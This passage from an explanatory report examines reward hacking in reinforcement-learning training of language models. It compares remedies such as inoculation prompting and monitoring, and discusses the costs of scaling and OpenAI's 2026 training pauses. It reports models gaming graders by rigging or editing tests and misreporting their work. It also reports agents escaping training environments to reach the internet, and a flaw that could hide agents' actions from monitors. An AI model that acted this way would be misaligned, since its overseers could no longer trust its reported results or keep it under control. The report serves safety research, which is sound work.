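With ordinary GRPO, the model cheated 53.6% of the time even when the system prompt forbade it. Inoculation reduced cheating only somewhat, with large differences between runs, and most of the gain in accuracy disappeared. Inoculation worked much better in *Countdown-Code*, which used different models and a different task, so its effectiveness seems to depend heavily on the setup.

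The large drop in cheating is convincing evidence that the persona penalty works against this loophole. Its advantage over the ordinary KL penalty is less certain, because the KL penalty also eliminated the cheating. The persona penalty kept more of the gain in accuracy, 44.2% compared with 40.7% under the training prompt. But the first figure varied by 3.8 points between runs and the second by 1.8, and a different strength of KL penalty might have done better. The cheating rate counts only wrong solutions with a rigged test, so it excludes correct solutions with a rigged test.

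The theory also doesn't fully predict the result. If the penalty protected only the default persona, the model should still have cheated under the training prompt, as it did in the SFT experiments. There, the penalty cut cheating under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7% but left it at 74.2% under the training prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues suggest that RL differs because the model has to try the cheat before training can reinforce it. A penalty that makes cheating rarer under all prompts may prevent that reinforcement from ever starting. If that is right, the method may work less well for cheats that a model already tries often.

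The penalty takes extra compute, since the model has to produce additional answers under the default prompt. It also needs a starting model whose default behaviour is worth protecting. The RL evidence so far comes from one small model and one loophole, and the researchers leave open whether the penalty also works in contexts that build up over a long conversation.

### Choosing between remedies

Developers can combine many of these remedies, because they act at different points. Filtering the tasks doesn't interfere with monitoring the attempts, and Anthropic recommends inoculation as one layer among several, according to Rogero. But most of these studies tested one remedy at a time, so they do not show how much a second remedy adds to the first. The table compares the remedies, including a cheaper form of debate with a single critique:

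| Remedy | Main cost | Errors it catches | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering tasks | An AI review of every task, and some lost sound tasks | Unclear instructions and tests that check the wrong thing | Copied solutions and other cheats on sound tasks |
| Monitoring attempts | Full records, a check of every attempt and regular updates | Known shortcuts, even if the final code is correct | Shortcuts missing from its list, and concealed cheating |
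| Process supervision | Labels for every step | Lucky answers reached through faulty reasoning | Steps that look sound to the judge, and tasks where steps are hard to judge |
| MONA | Approval of each step, and the loss of good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand | Plans in which one step sets up a later cheat | Cheats that fit into one step, and steps that mislead the overseer |
| A single critique | One extra model answer per attempt | Flaws that the critic can see and the judge can check | Flaws that the critic also misses, and false criticism that the judge believes |
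| Debate during training | Longer training and limits on what the critic can write | Wrong answers that would fool a judge working alone | Tricks that fool the judge despite the critic, and errors in matters of taste or values |
| Inoculation prompting | Almost no computing, but some loss of skill | The spread of permitted cheating to ordinary prompts | The faulty rewards themselves, and cheating set off by similar prompts |
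| Persona-preserving regularisation | Extra model answers during training | Cheats that the starting model rarely tries | Bad behaviour already present by default, and probably cheats the model already tries often |

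## How the pressure to scale selects training methods

Every remedy in the previous section uses more computing or labour, or reduces the skill that developers want from training. Developers decide which of these drawbacks to accept while they compete to release better models, and their decisions determine which training methods stay in use. This may explain why training keeps rewarding bad actions that no developer wants.

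### The selection argument

Developers keep the training methods that most improve models' measured performance for the money and labour spent. Careful checking costs more as tasks get longer, so methods that depend on it become harder to afford. Undetected cheating raises measured performance, so a method that produces it looks better than it is.

A change to the training method can therefore look like an improvement even if honest successes have fallen, or like a mistake when they have risen. For example, the Qwen Team's monitor would have looked like a mistake to anyone who saw only the ordinary pass rate.

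Pressure to scale can favor training methods that teach models to cheat, even if no developer wants this or knows it is happening. This process resembles natural selection only loosely, because developers can change what they measure and sometimes deliberately accept lower performance. The strength of the pressure depends on how much time and money it takes to check models' work and how much of the cheating developers can see.

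### What it costs to read every attempt

If a training run contains a million attempts and a skilled person needs 30 minutes to review each one, the review would take that person 500,000 hours, or 250 years at 2,000 working hours a year. At the same rate, reviewing R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would take about 1,325 years.

The 30 minutes is an assumption. A reviewer could check a repair to the calendar program in a minute or two, but might need half a day to follow an agent that changed dozens of files. At four hours each, reviewing a million attempts would take 2,000 working years.

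Developers can read a sample instead. They need to read about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a cheat that occurs once in a thousand attempts, which would take one person nine months at 30 minutes per attempt. If the cheat occurs once in 100,000 attempts, they need to read about 300,000, which would take 75 working years. Sampling is therefore a practical way to discover common cheats, provided that the reader recognises them. It can't replace the grader, because RL needs a score for every attempt.

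AI monitors can check every attempt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the monitored models use to produce their outputs. With a fixed amount of compute, developers can therefore run about 17% fewer attempts. Simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute.

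But these investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. An agent that edits a test file in its own folder might do none of these things, so the 20% may not cover a thorough check for cheating.

### What each kind of grader lacks

*The Verification Horizon* sets three requirements for a grader. *Scalability* means that developers can produce its rewards cheaply in the numbers that training needs. *Faithfulness* means that the rewards reflect what the user really wants. *Robustness* means that the grader's verdicts remain faithful on unusual inputs and under pressure from a model that is learning to exploit them. Most existing graders meet only two of the three:

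| Grader | Cheap at scale | Faithful to intent | Resistant to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Yes | No, they cover a thin layer of it | Relatively |
| AI judges | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert human review | No | Yes | Yes |

Some of these ratings are generous. Agents tamper with tests. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, evaluators approved more of a model's wrong answers after it was trained with RLHF, although they worked under time limits that an expert reviewer might not have.

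Developers also notice some of these failures sooner than others. If a grader is too expensive, they can't run the training. If it is unfaithful or easy to game, it still produces rewards, and the training curve may look excellent. Developers under pressure to scale therefore rule out human review first and keep using tests and AI judges despite their flaws.

Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why RL helps assumes that checking a solution is easier than finding one. The Qwen Team argues that the reverse is becoming true for coding agents, because models now write complicated programs easily and reliable checks are harder to build. It also considers a perfect grader unrealistic, citing Rice's theorem, which implies that no single procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves as required.

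The theorem gives limited support to this conclusion, because it doesn't rule out reliable checks for particular programs. A computer could quickly check a calendar program's answers for all 119,988 months from year 1 to year 9999. Most software is harder to check because nobody can list the right answers in advance.

For such work, the team has turned to graders that rely more on judgement. Training on feedback from real users raised a model's score on one private coding benchmark by 13.3 percentage points. The team calls users the most faithful graders, and relatively robust, because they judge whether the work was useful to them. This may be true of programmers who have to run the code, but the GPT‑4o update showed that user ratings can reward flattery.

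For the longest tasks, an AI agent checked finished software against its specification, and the team used the verdicts to choose training data. This data gave better results than the same amount of randomly chosen data. The verdicts were therefore informative, but the comparison doesn't show whether they would stay informative if a model were trained with RL to get good verdicts.

### How much computing goes to RL

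InstructGPT's RL stage was small. OpenAI's paper puts it at 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest model, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, or about 1.6%. (One petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day.)

The share has since grown. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. It also reports a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar jump from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. OpenAI's August 2026 statement mentions its "largest planned frontier RL run" but doesn't give the run's size. More RL usually means more attempts that nobody reads and stronger pressure to exploit any flaw in the grader.

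The pressure to scale influenced DeepSeek's choice of graders. The company wrote in its R1 paper that it avoided learned reward models when training R1-Zero because they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale RL, and because retraining them would have taken extra computing and complicated the process. It rejected process rewards for similar reasons, adding that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and to check for correctness, and that labelling them by hand does not scale.

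This only partly supports the selection argument. DeepSeek rejected these graders partly because of their cost, as the argument predicts, but also because models exploit them. In this case, the pressure to scale favoured a grader that was harder to exploit. Known answers make such exploitation easier to notice, because a team can see when a reward model's scores rise but accuracy on those answers does not. A team whose only measure is a test that the cheat passes would not get this warning.

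### Choosing a method by its scaling curve

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out how to choose between RL methods before paying for a full run. They found that this curve describes how the pass rate grows with computing:

$$R_C-R_0=(A-R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $R_C$ is the pass rate after an amount of compute $C$, and $A$ is the ceiling the method approaches. The model has made half of its total gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

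Consider two methods that start at a 20% pass rate, both with $B=1$. One has a ceiling of 52% and makes half its gain by 1,000 GPU-hours. The other has a ceiling of 61% but takes 3,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. The two ceilings are the ones the researchers measured without and with a fix for small numerical errors, and the other numbers are invented:

| GPU-hours | Method with the 52% ceiling | Method with the 61% ceiling |
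|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.0% | 30.3% |
| 16,000 | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| 100,000 | 51.7% | 59.8% |

A developer who compared the two methods after 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the one that does worse at scale. Khatri and colleagues found that the ranking of real methods can reverse in this way. They also found that curves fitted to the early part of a run can predict performance in the rest of it, including for one run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Developers can therefore select methods for large-scale performance without running each one at full scale.

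The researchers judged the methods by pass rates on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training. Some of the choices they made on this basis could also affect how fast a rare cheat spreads. Their starting method has no KL penalty, in line with other reports on large-scale training. They also compared three ways of scaling an attempt's advantage: dividing by the spread of scores in its group, dividing by the spread across the whole batch, and not dividing at all. All three performed similarly, and they chose the batch version because it was marginally better and they considered it sound in theory.

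Not dividing gives a rare cheat a much smaller boost, as the earlier example of eight attempts showed. A developer worried about rare cheats might therefore care about this choice even though it makes little difference to the pass rate. The study's approach was reasonable because mathematics problems with known answers offer few opportunities to cheat. But anyone who uses the same method to train coding agents also adopts these choices, and coding offers far more opportunities to cheat.

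A rising pass rate can also hide losses elsewhere. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Most often, RL raised the share of problems a model solved in one attempt but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a sample of 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

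RL did not always narrow what a model could do. One model had rarely solved a task called BoxNet before RL, but the share of BoxNet problems it solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51% after training. Cheng and colleagues also found that how reliable scaling curves are depends on the mix of training problems and the kind of task tested, so the predictions for mathematics may not carry over to other training.

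They explain the narrowing with a theory in which a model trained by RL without a KL penalty eventually uses only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. Similarly, in the earlier policy with three options, the more common way of passing gained on the other. The theory is about strategies that lead to correct answers, but if a grader accepted a cheat, the cheat would count as a valid strategy under the same mathematics.

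### The bitter lesson and its limits

Khatri and colleagues link the change in ranking between small and large compute budgets to the "bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL. Sutton argued that general methods that can use ever more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge, in fields such as chess, Go and speech recognition. He wrote that building in human knowledge helped at first but later held back progress.

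Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, apply this view to current AI in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that models are approaching the limits of what they can learn from human data and should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. The rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as heart rate for a health assistant or exam results for a tutor. User feedback would adjust which measurements count, so people could correct a reward that was causing harm.

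Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He accepts that such systems could become very capable, but argues that nobody knows how to design rewards that keep them from deceiving and manipulating people. For instance, a tutor rewarded for exam results could increase its reward by getting the questions in advance. A system rewarded based on user feedback has a reason to manipulate its users. Byrnes also doubts that people could correct the reward as they go, because a capable system might hide its behaviour or resist the correction.

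Games such as chess and Go are the clearest support for Sutton's view, but their rules define exactly who has won, so they are good evidence only that scaling works when the reward is right. When the reward is wrong, more optimisation can make the results worse, as Gao and colleagues found. Silver and Sutton's answer depends on people noticing a bad reward in time, and the main commercial objection to the selection argument also depends on people noticing the problem.

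### Why developers fix the cheating they can see

Competition gives developers a reason to find and remove cheating. Visible cheating is bad for business, because a customer who wants a working calendar program has no use for an edited test and may switch to another company's model. Faulty tasks also waste computing, because developers can't trust the rewards the model gets on them.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to drop the planned release of GPT‑6.1 Astra supports this. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the decision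 as a normal part of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

This is good evidence that commercial pressure can stop a release when tests reveal a fault. It is weaker evidence about training methods, because the decision came after training and the interview does not link the faults to any particular reward.

The incentive weakens when customers rarely discover a cheat. Assume that a cheat earns the developer as much as an honest success until a customer discovers it, which happens with probability $\delta$, and that each discovery costs as much as $K$ honest successes earn. On average, the cheat is then worth:

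$$1-\delta K$$

It hurts the developer only if $\delta K$ is greater than 1. If customers discover half of all cheats, $K$ must exceed 2. If they discover one in a thousand, $K$ must exceed 1,000, and if they discover none, the developer loses nothing.

Cheating can also harm customers who never discover it. If an agent edits a test instead of fixing the bug, the program may fail later, and the customer will complain without knowing the cause. The faulty database program in SpecBench, for example, would soon have disappointed its users. Such complaints give developers a reason to trace the failures, even when they missed the cheating that caused them.

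This incentive disappears when the result still looks right. The restaurant customer in Dragan's example was happy with the reservation, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators were often satisfied with wrong answers. When customers know no more than the grader did, they approve of the same bad actions, and competition favours the training method that produced them.

Fixing visible cheating also raises the share of the remaining cheating that is hidden. If 8% of a model's passes are visible cheats and 2% are hidden ones, removing nine tenths of the visible cheats leaves 0.8% visible and 2% hidden. Total cheating falls by almost three quarters, but the hidden share rises from 20% to about 71%.

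### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their RL training over safety concerns. A simple version of the selection argument would not predict this, because each pause gave up progress that competitors could still make.

OpenAI's first pause followed a July incident in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have critical hacking abilities. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. It spent the time securing its training environments and extending its monitoring, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving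 our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

OpenAI soon had to stop again after a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access on 20 September, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. RL training resumed on 1 October, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

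During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its training environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and reported finding no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

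An outside review was less reassuring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in a pilot review earlier that year, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

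OpenAI's pauses followed break-ins and escapes, which are dangerous and hard to ignore. An agent that quietly earned rewards by editing tests would probably not have stopped a training run. The pauses therefore show that developers will accept delays after an obvious failure, but we can learn little from them about undetected cheating. Besides containment measures, OpenAI promised better reward models and more training against exploiting weaknesses in rewards and graders. It also named reward hacking among the behaviours that become more dangerous as models gain new abilities.

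### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to amount to a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence about the risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

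The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should avoid reinforcing reward hacks, have both AI agents and people check the training data, and adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Automated graders should also not see the model's written reasoning, because the model might then learn to keep its intentions out of the text that monitors read. The guidelines cover only RL training, not the later use of the model.

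Others concern who decides whether training proceeds. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, another team member must write a dissenting report on possible flaws in the safety case. Senior research and safety leaders then review it, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert.

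If developers follow these rules, they will keep using a training method only if it scores well and they can show that they looked for cheating that the training rewarded. But the people with a veto work for the company that is harmed by delays, and their evidence comes partly from monitors that may miss the cheating. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases, and acknowledged that its new requirements slow model releases.

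Outside assessors may provide better evidence. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will use saved versions of models and training data to examine, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert safeguards. Apollo will publish its findings. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Subversion is a much narrower category than cheating, so even a favourable report would leave many rewarded bad actions unexamined.

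A company that takes such precautions alone may fall behind those that do not. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December, describes OpenAI's complaint that its pause was costly and that it could not know whether other developers applied comparable standards. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, therefore propose shared standards under which developers must demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models exceed set levels of ability. They do not say who would enforce these standards. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

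OpenAI wants to base the levels on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. R1-Zero's results in mathematics show how much of that improvement can come from RL. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore miss much of what a model gains from RL, the stage of training where graders reward bad actions. Outsiders cannot verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published for its own models, because they come from its internal code.
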